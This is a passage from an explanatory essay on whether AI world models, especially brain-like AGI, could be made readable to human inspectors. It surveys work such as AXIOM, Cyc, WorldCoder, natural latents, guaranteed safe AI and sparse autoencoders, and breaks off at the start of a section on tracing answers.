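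Language models show similarities too. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the odd-one-out task to ChatGPT-3.5 and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Du's team used millions of answers to score each object on 66 dimensions. People could interpret many of these dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The dimensions also matched activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces and places. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reports that models with access to images made more human-like choices than the others.

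These 66 dimensions are a summary of the models' answers, not parts found inside the models. The method also requires every score to be zero or positive and favours scores near zero, which tends to produce dimensions that people can name. Du and colleagues therefore have good evidence of human-like judgments, but their result doesn't show where to look in a network.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that similar structure can develop in models trained only to predict text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' ratings closely matched people's on qualities such as emotion, but matched less well on how things feel to the touch or how people move when using them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, apparently because it had also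 learned from images. A robot that learned by handling objects might close more of this gap.

Brain-like learning is therefore not necessary for human-like concepts, at least as these tests measure them. This could help Forch's plan, which would then need less neuroscience. But language models learn from text that people wrote, which already describes the world in human concepts. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to go beyond what people have written and form new concepts from its own experience, and these tests don't measure how human-like those new concepts would be.

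### AXIOM

The developers of two recent systems make a stronger claim than similarity, namely that people can read the systems' internal parts. One of them is AXIOM, from the company VERSES, which plays simple video games by modelling them as a few interacting objects. As *AXIOM* (2025) explains, the program first groups the pixels on the screen into objects, each with a position, colour and shape. It then sorts the objects into types. It also keeps a list of simple motions, each of which predicts an object's next state *x*′ from its current state *x*:

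*x*′ = *Dx* + *b*

For a ball that falls three pixels per frame, *D* leaves the state unchanged and *b* subtracts three from the height. Another part of the program learns when each motion applies, using information such as the object's type, the player's last action and the distance to the nearest object. For example, when the ball reaches the paddle, this part switches the ball's motion from falling to bouncing.

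AXIOM learns one frame at a time. If no existing component of the model explains a new observation well enough, it adds one. Every 500 frames it looks for components to merge, so several records of missing the ball can become a general prediction of losing points at the bottom of the screen. To choose an action, it simulates sequences of actions and favours those it predicts will bring reward or useful information.

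The developers compared AXIOM with two neural-network systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games that they had designed. Each system had only 10,000 steps to learn. These are the average total scores on six of the games:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
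| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |

The paper describes AXIOM as equal or better in every game, but AXIOM's average scores were lower in Drive and Cross. It still learned several games much faster than the other systems, and it used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

The main evidence that people can read AXIOM is a set of pictures showing where it predicts objects will go over the next 32 frames and which parts of the screen it associates with reward or punishment. The developers did not ask anyone else to predict AXIOM's behaviour from its model, but they did use their own understanding of it to fix a problem. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM classified the objects as new types and its score dipped. Because the developers knew which part was responsible, they could make AXIOM identify objects by shape alone, and its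 performance recovered.

AXIOM is readable because its designers decided in advance that a world consists of objects with positions, colours and shapes. They acknowledge that AXIOM did not discover these assumptions itself. The assumptions suit a game in which every object is a patch of a single colour, but not a scene such as a tabby cat on a patterned cushion.

### Dragon Hatchling

Dragon Hatchling, or BDH, is a language model from the company Pathway. It takes more from the brain than AXIOM does and builds in fewer assumptions about the world. *The Dragon Hatchling (2025)* presents it as a large network of neuron-like units. Their activity is never negative, and only a small fraction of them are active at any moment. A standard transformer looks back over stored information about earlier words. BDH instead keeps its memory of a text in the strengths of the connections between units. If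 unit *j* has activity *x*ⱼ and unit *i* then has activity *y*ᵢ, the connection between them changes roughly as follows:

σᵢⱼ ← σᵢⱼ + *y*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

This is a Hebbian rule, like the one in Monty, but it covers only short-term memory. BDH gets its lasting knowledge from backpropagation.

Pathway's researchers report that BDH performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers with the same number of parameters, from 10 million to 1 billion. That is a respectable result for a new design, although GPT-2 dates from 2019. They also found individual connections that became stronger when a text mentioned a particular concept, such as a currency or a country. This is better evidence of readability than similar judgments would be, because it links a meaning to a particular part of the network.

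However, the researchers started with a few concepts and looked for connections that tracked them. An inspector who wants to know everything a model represents has to start with the connections, many of which may not correspond to any word. A network of 30,000 units has 900 million possible connections.

### Ten million unlabelled nodes

Byrnes asked Forch to imagine a brain-like model with about 10 million unlabeled nodes and 1 billion connections. Each connection records how strongly one numbered node implies another. One connection might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but the inspectors would see only two node numbers and a strength. A plan would be a list of a few thousand active nodes. Byrnes asked how anyone could tell from this list whether the plan would kill 200 million people.

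If one person labeled one node or connection a minute and worked 2,000 hours a year, the nodes would take about 83 years and the connections about 8,300. Ten thousand people could label all the connections in ten months, so the constraint is mostly money. At $30 an hour, the nodes would cost about $5 million and the connections about $500 million, which a large AI company could afford if the labels were worth having.

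A minute per label is optimistic. It might be enough for the hubcap, but some nodes could stand for patterns no one has ever noticed. Labels alone also wouldn't explain a plan, because the meaning of 3,000 active nodes depends on how they combine. Reading a plan would be far easier if Forch is right that fewer than a hundred high-level states would be active at once, but his number and Byrnes's are both guesses.

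AI could speed up the labelling, but the labels might be wrong. A thousand copies of a language model, each labelling one item per second, would finish the nodes in under three hours and the connections in under twelve days. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), researchers had AI models describe 1,059 dimensions extracted from vision networks. The AI models saw the same grids of images as human raters. The researchers used the descriptions to classify each dimension as semantic, visual, both or neither, and these classifications matched the majority of the human raters for 52% of the dimensions.

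This figure depends partly on where the researchers drew the lines between the four types, so it doesn't directly measure how many descriptions were accurate. But the descriptions themselves could differ a great deal. For one dimension, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna both described the pictures as showing mostly round objects, while Claude Sonnet 5 described them as having no consistent theme.

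Even if labels improved so much that only 1% were wrong, a plan with 3,000 active nodes would contain about 30 mislabelled ones. Errors would probably be most common among unfamiliar concepts, where an inspector most needs help. Automation therefore solves much of the speed problem, but people still have to decide which labels to trust. Some of the more elaborate tools that researchers have developed for reading mainstream networks might also work on a brain-like model.

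### A model that keeps changing

All these labels describe the model at one moment. Byrnes expects any brain-like AGI to learn continually, with no basic difference between its training and its use. In one of his examples, an AGI knows that people usually buy less of something when its price rises, then reads that many studies find no loss of jobs from minimum wages. It develops a more complicated understanding that accounts for both. The node that an inspector labelled "minimum wage" last week might still be there, but it would now have different connections and lead to different predictions.

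By Byrnes's rough estimate of five edits a second, the model would change 432,000 times a day. At a minute per edit, checking a single robot would take 900 people working eight-hour shifts. Five copies of the language model could keep up only if each could judge an edit in a second.

Most edits would probably matter much less than the one about minimum wages. When the robot learns that someone has moved the cat's bowl, it can record this with existing concepts, and the labels for "cat" and "bowl" are still right. Inspectors could concentrate on new concepts and large changes to old ones. But they would need a reliable way to detect these, and a long series of small edits can also change what a concept means.

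The timing of learning also affects how easily people could inspect a brain-like learner. A reader of Byrnes's introductory series questioned whether remembering a stranger's name for a minute changes the brain's connections, and suggested that brains may first hold new information in a temporary form and make much of it permanent later, perhaps during sleep. Byrnes thought that even short-term learning changes connections, though he said he could be wrong. He also thought that most of the cortex usually needs several exposures to something before its connections change, while the hippocampus can learn from a single experience. If engineers could keep temporary and permanent learning apart, inspectors could review the permanent changes once a night while the robot was charging.

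The owners could also stop the learning after an inspection. Today's language models are useful even though their weights stay fixed while people use them. But Byrnes likens being unable to learn continually to having complete amnesia for new events. A frozen robot could keep washing familiar glasses, but it would lack the ability to master a new trade over several months, the kind of ability that worries Byrnes. So freezing works best for the systems he considers least dangerous.

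### Similar to people or readable by people?

Human-like concepts aren't necessarily readable, as the two codes for the robot's glasses show. The mixed code is a rotated version of the separate code, so the distance between any two glasses is the same in both. A researcher who used these distances to compare the robot's judgments of similarity with a person's would give both codes the same score. But a technician could find a neuron for how full the glass is only in the separate code. Even a network that does very well on such a test may have unreadable individual neurons.

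People cannot read the connections in another person's brain, even though it is very similar to their own. Byrnes asks his readers to imagine trying to judge how well Magnus Carlsen is playing chess from a printout of all the connections in his brain during the game. A reader replied that this would be unnecessary, because engineers could train the AI to make predictions about things people do understand, such as the future climate, and judge those instead. Byrnes accepted the point and revised the passage. Judging predictions is closer to how people deal with each other, since they mostly learn what others think by asking them. But people who relied on such predictions would be trusting the system's reports about its world model without having read the model.

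Experts often can't fully explain what they know. Many people who sort day-old chicks by sex, for example, learned through long practice and struggle to say what they look for. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) worked out with an experienced sorter which detail mattered, then wrote a short set of instructions that raised beginners' accuracy on photographs from about 60% to 84%. The knowledge was simple enough to explain once the researchers had found it, but they had an expert to question and a right answer to check against. An inspector who finds a new concept in a machine with more knowledge than any person may have no such expert or answer.

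Likeness to people can still help a technician who has isolated a pattern of activity, because they will recognise "cat" sooner than a category that no person uses. It helps much less with isolating the pattern. AXIOM's developers avoided that difficulty by deciding where its parts would go, and its model is readable even though children don't think of a bouncing ball as a list of linear equations.

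## Can a transparent world model be built directly?

AXIOM uses model parts chosen in advance, which was possible because its games contain little besides coloured shapes. To build a readable model of a kitchen, which contains much more, engineers could write down what they know, have software propose rules and test them against observations, or find a procedure that discovers the structure of the world from data. Engineers have been writing down knowledge by hand for forty years, and software that proposes rules already works in simple games, but automatic discovery is still mostly a plan.

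### Writing the knowledge by hand

The largest attempt to write down common sense is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat thought programs made silly mistakes because they lacked facts so obvious that nobody bothers to state them, such as that a glass holds water only while it is upright. His team entered these facts as statements in formal logic. From statements such as "cats are animals" and "heavy objects can injure animals", Cyc's software can conclude that a full laundry basket could injure a cat on a chair, and list the statements it used. Statements hold only in particular contexts, so Dracula can be a vampire in one context while vampires don't exist in another.

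By 2017 Cyc had about 1.5 million terms. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu estimated that it contained about 30 million statements and had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. That averages nearly $7 and eight minutes of work per statement.

Cyc did find users. The Cleveland Clinic used it to help medical researchers search patient records. A researcher typed a question in English, and Cyc used its knowledge of operations and infections to help turn it into a precise query. American government agencies paid for a similar knowledge base about terrorist groups. Both projects required a lot of specialised knowledge on top of Cyc's common sense.

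Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, but it never reached that point, and its mistakes suggest why. Cyc once had the facts that people have no electrical parts and that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor. It treated Fred-while-shaving as an object with electrical parts, and generated the question of whether he was still a person. The programmers could fix each such mistake by adding another statement, but they had no way of knowing how many mistakes were left. General-purpose reasoning over so many statements was also slow, so they wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules. Cyc also had no senses, so although it could reason about cats, it couldn't find one in a photograph.

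Anyone with access to Cyc can read any of its 30 million statements, but reading them all at a minute each would take 250 working years. So even with a hand-written model, people look up the parts they need and trust the rest. Most outsiders can't even look up parts of it, because Lenat's company kept most of Cyc private and withdrew its free version, OpenCyc, in 2017.

### Programs that write their own rules

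Large language models can now write much of the code that Cyc's staff would have written by hand. In *WorldCoder* (2024), Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis had a language model write a world model as a Python program. The program takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state and any reward. An agent acts in the world and compares what happens with the predictions. When a prediction is wrong, the language model uses the error to revise the code.

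Suppose an agent in a small grid world wants to reach a room behind a blue door. This table shows three rules that the language model might propose, and whether each correctly predicts what the agent observes:

| What the agent does | What happens | "Using a door opens it" | "Any key opens any door" | "A key opens doors of its own colour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the yellow door with no key | It stays shut | Wrong | Right | Right |
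| Uses the yellow door with the yellow key | It opens | Right | Right | Right |
| Uses the blue door with the yellow key | It stays shut | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The first observation refutes the simplest rule, and the language model replaces it with "any key opens any door". That rule survives until the agent tries the yellow key on the blue door. The revised program contains a line that a technician could check at a glance:

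```
if action == "use" and key and key.colour == door.colour:
    door.is_open = True
```

All three observations also fit the rule that any key opens the yellow door and nothing opens the blue one. WorldCoder requires its model to be optimistic, which means the program must fit the observations and also allow at least one plan that reaches the reward. If nothing opened the blue door, no such plan would exist, so WorldCoder rejects that rule and the agent looks for a blue key. If the blue key doesn't work either, the language model revises the program again to fit the new observation.

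In grid worlds, WorldCoder learned from far fewer actions than deep RL systems needed, partly because its language model had already been trained on text about keys and doors. Much of the knowledge that speeds up the search therefore comes from a network that people can't read, although they can check the finished program without understanding that network.

A deterministic program has trouble with a lock that sometimes jams, because one failure refutes the rule. *PoE-World* (2025), by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij, Ellis and colleagues, replaces the single program with many small ones, each of which assigns probabilities to what might happen next. It multiplies their predictions together:

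*p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) ∝ *p*₁(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)^θ₁ × *p*₂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)^θ₂ × …

Here *s* is the state, *a* is the action, *s*′ is the next state, and each θ is a weight that the system fits to the data. Suppose one small program gives odds of 99 to 1 that doors stay shut, and another gives odds of 99 to 1 that a door opens when the agent uses the matching key. With equal weights, the two predictions cancel out and the door has a 50% chance of opening. If the lock jams one time in four, the system can fit this by keeping the first program's weight at 1 and raising the second's to about 1.24, which gives odds of 3 to 1 that the door opens. Without a key, only the first program applies, and the door has a 1% chance of opening.

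Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, where it learned from short demonstrations. Montezuma's Revenge also has keys and doors, along with ladders, ropes and a skull that kills the player. These games are much more complex than a grid, but the learned model is a little harder to read. A technician can still understand each small program separately, but the prediction depends on the weights of all the programs.

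Both systems also start with a list of objects. The agent knows that there is a yellow key at a certain position, whereas a household robot gets only the pixels from its camera. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, propose ways to bridge this gap by training a network so that particular internal numbers stand for physical quantities such as position and speed. If engineers have exact measurements, they can train the network to match them. If they know only that a glass is between 10 and 20 centimetres from the edge, they can penalise estimates outside that range. With no labels at all, they can still penalise jerky motion, using the sum of

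(*p*ₜ − 2*p*ₜ₊₁ + *p*ₜ₊₂)²

over time, where *p*ₜ is the estimated position at time *t*. A glass that slides from 10 to 11 to 12 gets no penalty, while one that jumps from 11 to 15 gets a penalty of 9.

This works best for quantities that engineers can name and measure. For a self-driving car, Peper and colleagues suggest separate parts of the model for the car's motion, its interactions with other road users, and whatever else matters. They accept that the last part would be built in the usual, uninterpretable way. In a kitchen, that part would have to cover a great deal.

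### Compressing the world into readable code

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes to find the structure automatically, without anyone choosing the quantities first. Ruthenis wants a standalone world model powerful enough to help people solve AI alignment, for example by providing methods for interpreting neural networks. Reading the model would be somewhat like reading a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. He thinks reading it would be hard, but much easier than making the scientific discoveries in it.

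Ruthenis's argument starts from how people cope with complexity. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, yet can understand an economy by thinking about companies and a body by thinking about organs. They can predict what a recession will do to one company without working out what it will do to all the others. Ruthenis concludes that this reflects the world itself as well as the human mind. In his view, the world can be described in layers, each of them simple for someone who already understands the earlier ones.

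He then proposes to find these layers by compression. Suppose the robot has recorded 1,000 falling objects at 30 moments each. It could store all 30,000 heights, or just 1,000 starting heights, one law of falling and a few small corrections. The shorter record contains the law as a separate item. Ruthenis expects that, with enough varied data, the shortest description will include each regularity only once and build higher-level concepts from lower-level ones.

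A very short description could still be unreadable, so Ruthenis would measure length in a language that people understand, such as Python. If the compressor does better with some alien set of concepts, it must first define them in Python, and the definitions count towards the total. A neural network would be a long definition because the compressor would have to list every weight. He therefore expects the compressor to reach the alien concepts through a chain of short definitions that people can follow.

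He also argues that readability adds only a fixed cost. For any data *x*,

*K*_Python(*x*) ≤ *K*_other(*x*) + *c*,

where *K* is the length of the shortest description in each language and *c* is the length of a Python interpreter for the other language. The inequality is correct, but it doesn't make the result readable. A few lines of Python can run a neural network with a billion weights, and the weights are as hard to understand as before. The argument depends on the further claim that a structured description of the world is shorter than the list of weights. Even then, no general method can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, and a search for a good one could take too long to be useful.

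Shortness and readability can also conflict. Programmers sometimes compete to write the shortest program for a task, and the winning entries are notoriously hard to read. Ruthenis expects some conflict of this kind and hopes that engineers can limit it with practical adjustments.

Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. "Abstraction-learning" means finding the high-level concept that a set of low-level measurements has in common, such as the cat behind many patches of fur. "Truesight" means recognising a concept when it turns up in different measurements, as when the cat moves to another chair and affects different pixels. "Dataset-assembly" means collecting suitable examples. The problems depend on one another, since a system needs many examples of cats to learn the concept but has to recognise cats to collect the examples. In September 2025 he considered the theory of abstraction-learning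 well developed, had not yet formalised truesight, and had only preliminary ideas about dataset-assembly. His optimistic estimate for the whole project was three to five years.

His plan requires the system to end up with a symbolic model, but not to learn by manipulating symbols. It could search for the model with neural networks or another method. He agrees that learning by manipulating symbols has usually failed, because it is hard to search through possible symbolic models for a better one.

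### Natural latents

For abstraction-learning, Ruthenis relies on work by John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study when two minds that model the world differently must share a concept. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they call any unobserved variable in a model a "latent" and define a "natural latent" by two conditions.

Suppose half the coins in a box land heads 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Someone takes out a coin and tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the two batches of results and let Λ be the type of coin. If we know Λ, the first batch gives no further help in predicting the second:

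*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

This is the mediation condition. The redundancy condition requires that either batch is enough to work out Λ:

*H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≈ 0 and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≈ 0

*H* is the remaining uncertainty about Λ, in bits. Here it is tiny, because guessing the coin's type from the majority of 1,000 tosses would be wrong about once in ten billion times. With batches of ten tosses, the guess would be wrong about 27% of the time, and the coin's type would no longer be a good natural latent.

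Mediation can be approximate as well. In that case *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ), the information that the batches still share once Λ is known, must be close to zero. Other candidates for Λ fail one condition or the other:

| Candidate for Λ | Does it account for everything the batches share? | Can we recover it from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| The type of coin | Yes | Almost always |
| The exact number of heads in the first batch | Yes | No, only from the first |
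| The fact that someone tossed a coin | No | Yes |

Wentworth and Lorell proved that a natural latent is determined by any other variable that satisfies the mediation condition. Such a variable must capture everything the two batches have in common, including the natural latent. So if a technician and the robot make the same predictions about two parts of the kitchen, and the technician's concept is a natural latent for those parts, then whatever variables the robot uses to explain the connection between the parts must contain the technician's concept.

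They also proved the converse. The robot's explanatory variable could be its raw observations of one part of the kitchen or of the other. A concept guaranteed to be translatable in both cases must be recoverable from either part, so only natural latents have this guarantee.

The guarantee still holds approximately when there are small errors. In a harder example, the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the concept is whether most of the first 1,000 tosses came up heads. The second batch predicts this well, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

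The theorem is useful, but it doesn't give the technician a way to interpret the robot. It guarantees that some function converts the robot's variables into the technician's concept, without limiting how complicated that function is. It also requires the technician and the robot to make the same predictions about the observations in question. One reader of Ruthenis's agenda pointed out that people kept the concept of water when they discovered that it is H₂O, even though the discovery changed their predictions.

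A second result took longer to prove. Some natural latents contain irrelevant random noise, and Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a noisy one exists, a nearly noise-free one does too. In 2025 they announced a proof in which the errors grew by a factor of about 9, but other researchers found an invalid step that they couldn't repair. In 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a new proof, which was verified with the proof-checking program Lean. An independent researcher who had already written his own formal version of the conjecture also confirmed it. But the factor was now 1,771, so if the noisy latent had errors of 0.001 bits, the proof would only guarantee that the other's errors were below 1.8 bits. A coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. Other contributors have since reduced the factor to 96, and the best possible value may be close to 2.

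There is still no practical algorithm for finding natural latents in something like camera footage. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a 2024 post, describes a method that works in principle. Suppose there are three batches of tosses of the same coin. For each batch, the method estimates the coin's bias from the other two, then generates an imaginary batch from that estimate. Resampling randomizes the accidental details of each batch, so the imaginary batches keep only what the real ones had in common.

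The post tests this on 24 noisy measurements of one number. The resampled data did slightly better on redundancy than the number itself, with an error of 2.131 bits compared with 2.139. But the calculation requires the probability of each measurement given all the others. The researchers could calculate this exactly because they had designed the data, and nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for a kitchen. When a reader asked how to find natural latents in the language model Llama, the reply was that researchers would probably guess a latent by any means available and then check it against the conditions. How to do that check was still an open question.

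Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) calls natural latents a major foothold, but reports that his and Lorell's main focus is now finding the next one. Natural latents indicate which information matters over long distances and times. They tell us much less about how to represent that information, or about the laws connecting high-level variables, which a world model needs to make predictions. For a gas, they might pick out temperature and volume without giving the law that relates them to pressure.

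### Objections to Ruthenis's plan

Readers of the agenda raised several objections in the comments, and Ruthenis answered most of them. One reader doubted his premise that people can read their own world models, arguing that much of an expert's knowledge is intuitive, such as a scientist's sense of which experiments are worth doing. Ruthenis replied that people can still retrieve "cats", "trees" and "grammar" as concepts and reason with them, even if they can't define them in terms of basic operations. He added that everything a person consciously knows has this form, including all of science and technology.

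The reader answered that science is a collective effort, so it accumulates only the ideas that people can explain to one another. The steps inside a single scientist's head may be much less explicit. This seems right, and the chick sorters' difficulty in explaining their skill supports it. But Ruthenis needs only a model that people could understand as well as they understand their own concepts, and the reader agreed that such a model would provide a lot of new knowledge.

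The reader doubted that a readable world model could compete with ordinary AI. He guessed, "with huge uncertainty", that making a model readable would set it back about four GPT generations, so one extracted from a hypothetical GPT-10 might be about as useful as GPT-6. If the gap is that large, rival developers will have more powerful unreadable systems long before a readable model can help with them.

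Another reader expected the gap to grow because computing power increases much faster than the supply of researchers, an argument related to the bitter lesson. Ruthenis replied that his process would be automatic until the last step, when people read the result. He also thinks language models already learn roughly the right structure, so the remaining task is to translate it. The reader doubted that anyone could automate the earlier steps without first building AI that can automate AI research in general. By then, the plan would be much less useful to human researchers.

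A researcher in program induction (inferring programs from examples) objected that the plan needs a revolution in that field, or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis answered that many achievements look impossible from the wrong field, and that he would use different tools, including natural abstractions and recent deep learning. The researcher pointed out that his field has used neural methods for years and studied layered concepts for decades. He mentioned the work of Ellis, a co-author of both WorldCoder and PoE-World, and asked what advantage Ruthenis had over existing work, including Cyc. Ruthenis called this a good question but offered to answer privately, partly because a powerful compression method could also help people build dangerous AI.

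That secrecy may be sensible, but it makes the plan hard to assess. The published version explains why a readable model might exist, but the method for finding one is missing or unpublished. Byrnes remarked that the project, if it succeeded, would come close to reverse-engineering the neocortex, which he constantly urges people not to do. Ruthenis agreed that this was ironic. If Byrnes is right, building a readable model directly may require a discovery about as hard as the one it was supposed to avoid.

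### Does a powerful model have to be incomprehensible?

A further objection came from a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considered programs that try to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. He measured the complexity *K* of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a predictor *p* can learn to predict every computable sequence with a complexity of up to *n*, then

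*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

where *c* is a constant. A powerful general predictor must therefore be complex itself.

The proof constructs a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor *p* predicts. Suppose *p* first predicts 0, and after that always predicts that the last digit will repeat. The opposing sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and *p* is wrong every time. Generating this sequence takes only *p* and a short instruction to reverse its predictions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than *p*. Every predictor fails on the opposing sequence built from it in this way. A predictor that succeeds on all sequences of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of nearly *n* or more.

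Ruthenis replied that complexity in this sense doesn't make something "a monolithic, irreducibly complex mess". Wikipedia is too complex for anyone to hold in their head, but people can use it because they look up only what they need. The numbers in a telephone directory follow no pattern, so no short program could reproduce them, but a person can find one name among a million in about 20 steps by repeatedly halving the alphabetical list.

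Legg's theorem also concerns predictors that can handle every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences designed to make them fail. A useful world model has to predict only the world it is in. The theorem also doesn't rule out the short learning algorithm that Byrnes expects to find in the cortex, since that algorithm could acquire most of its complexity from experience.

Storing every possible object separately could also make a model too large. Ruthenis expects the model to store parts and combine them when needed, as people do. For example, people can imagine a triangular light bulb by combining "triangular" with "light bulb", even if they had no concept of one before.

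Finding an entry is easier than understanding a prediction, though. A commenter on Wentworth's update used methanol as an example. Chemists can read the code of a simulation that gives its freezing point as −98°C, but nobody can explain intuitively why it isn't −96°C, because the answer comes from a huge number of small interactions, none of which is important alone. Similarly, a technician might be able to check every rule about glass in a readable model of the kitchen and still be unable to explain why it predicts that this glass will survive a fall. A complex model may still have a structure that people can navigate, but some of its predictions may have no short explanation.

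### A readable model as an aid to reading others

Byrnes has proposed a less ambitious use for a large readable model, as a reference for people who are trying to understand an AGI. He doesn't expect it to replace the AGI's own world model, which he thinks will grow to terabytes and include concepts that people have never had. His *A better open-source human-legible world-model* (2022) describes an interpretability tool as an interface between the contents of a black box and things that people understand. The readable model would supply the things that people understand, and a companion tool would match the model's entries to a network's internal variables. The matching might be imperfect, with several entries for one variable or several variables for one entry.

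This could shorten the search through the ten million unlabelled nodes that Byrnes described to Forch. An inspector could start with a labelled concept of a cat, connected to fur, sleep and animals, and look for a node with similar connections. But Cyc's 1.5 million terms would cover at most 15% of the nodes, even if each one matched a different node, and its 30 million statements would cover at most 3% of the billion connections. Concepts that the AGI had invented would probably have no match.

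Byrnes once suggested buying Cyc and making it public, though he would use machine learning instead if it could produce something better and cheaper. He wants a model with clear labels, fewer errors and estimates of its own uncertainty. People already build large knowledge databases for other purposes, but he thinks it would be quite a coincidence if these suited AGI interpretability.

He gives the project three stars out of five, and kept that rating when he revised the list in January 2026. He isn't confident that any of his reasons for wanting it is both correct and extremely important. He sees perhaps a 50% chance that future AGI programmers wouldn't use even an excellent readable model, or would gain little from it over a mediocre one. He gives five stars to proving anything rigorous about what the entries in a learned world model mean, although that problem may be intractable.

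In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a readable model for a different purpose, to prove that an AI is safe. Their systems would have three components: a mathematical world model that describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. For the robot, the specification might forbid putting anything heavy on an animal. The verifier would have to show that no permitted action does so, or that the probability is below some limit.

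A trained black-box simulator would give the weakest assurance of the several forms the world model could take. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer models whose causes and effects human experts have fully checked, or models that mathematicians have shown to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. AI could help write these models, but people would need to be able to audit them.

Errors matter more here than in Byrnes's proposal. If his reference model has no entry for kittens, one of the AGI's nodes stays unlabelled and the inspectors know that they haven't identified it. But a verifier whose world model has no kittens could prove that the robot is safe while a kitten is asleep under the blanket, because a proof that is valid for the model can still be wrong about the house. The method is therefore better suited to machines in restricted settings, where engineers can list nearly everything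 that matters, than to robots in a home.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. Byrnes welcomes the extra reason to build readable models. In his January 2026 revision, he listed guaranteed safe AI and natural abstractions among work at least vaguely related to proving what a learned model means. But he had not yet found a research programme he believed could lead all the way to AGI alignment.

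## How well can researchers interpret trained networks today?

Byrnes's reference model and Forch's plan both depend on people being able to interpret a trained network. Researchers can experiment on a network far more freely than on a brain, which has let them work out the whole method that a few small networks use and some of the steps inside large ones. Most of what happens in a large language model is still unexplained.

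### What access makes possible

| What a researcher wants | In a trained network | In a brain |
|---|---|---|
| The connections | Every weight, exactly | Complete maps only for small animals such as worms and flies, made after death |
| The activity | Every unit at every step | About 75,000 neurons in the MICrONS mouse |
| Repetition | The same input gives almost exactly the same activity | The animal tires and remembers the last trial |
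| Intervention | Change any single number | Reach some cells with electrodes, drugs or light |
| Copies | As many as the computers can hold | None |

The household robot's technician could save the learned model *M*, let the robot have one experience *e*, and compare the updated model with the saved copy. A connectome doesn't allow this comparison.

Only people who have the weights get these advantages. Anthropic can examine any unit in its Claude models, while outsiders mostly study smaller, open models. Access alone isn't enough, however. Jonas and Kording had full access to a microprocessor and still couldn't recover how it worked, so researchers who study networks have had to invent their own methods.

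### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as one likely reason. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

Suppose the robot has two neurons for three concepts, and gives each concept its own pattern of activity:

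cat = (1, 0), glass = (−0.5, 0.87), bowl = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, the next layer multiplies the current activity by that concept's pattern, entry by entry, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only a cat is present, the readings are correctly 1 for the cat and 0 for the others. If a cat and a glass are present, both of their readings are 0.5. If all three objects are present, their patterns cancel and all three readings are 0. Superposition therefore works well when few concepts are active at once. But a technician who watched only the second neuron would see its activity rise for glasses and fall for bowls, and would find no neuron dedicated to either.

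A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts the activity *x* into a longer list of features, *f*, and rebuilds *x* from them. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

‖*x* − *Wf*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

Each column of *W* is the pattern for one feature. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises the use of many features. The activity (1, 0) could come from one unit of "cat", or from two units of "cat", one of "glass" and one of "bowl", since equal amounts of all three cancel out. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so the autoencoder learns to use "cat" alone. A person or another AI then looks at what activates the feature and names it.

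The penalty also makes the copy slightly inaccurate. With λ at 0.1, the best value for the "cat" feature is 0.95 instead of 1. Errors like this add up when researchers try to follow a computation through many layers.

### Tracing one answer

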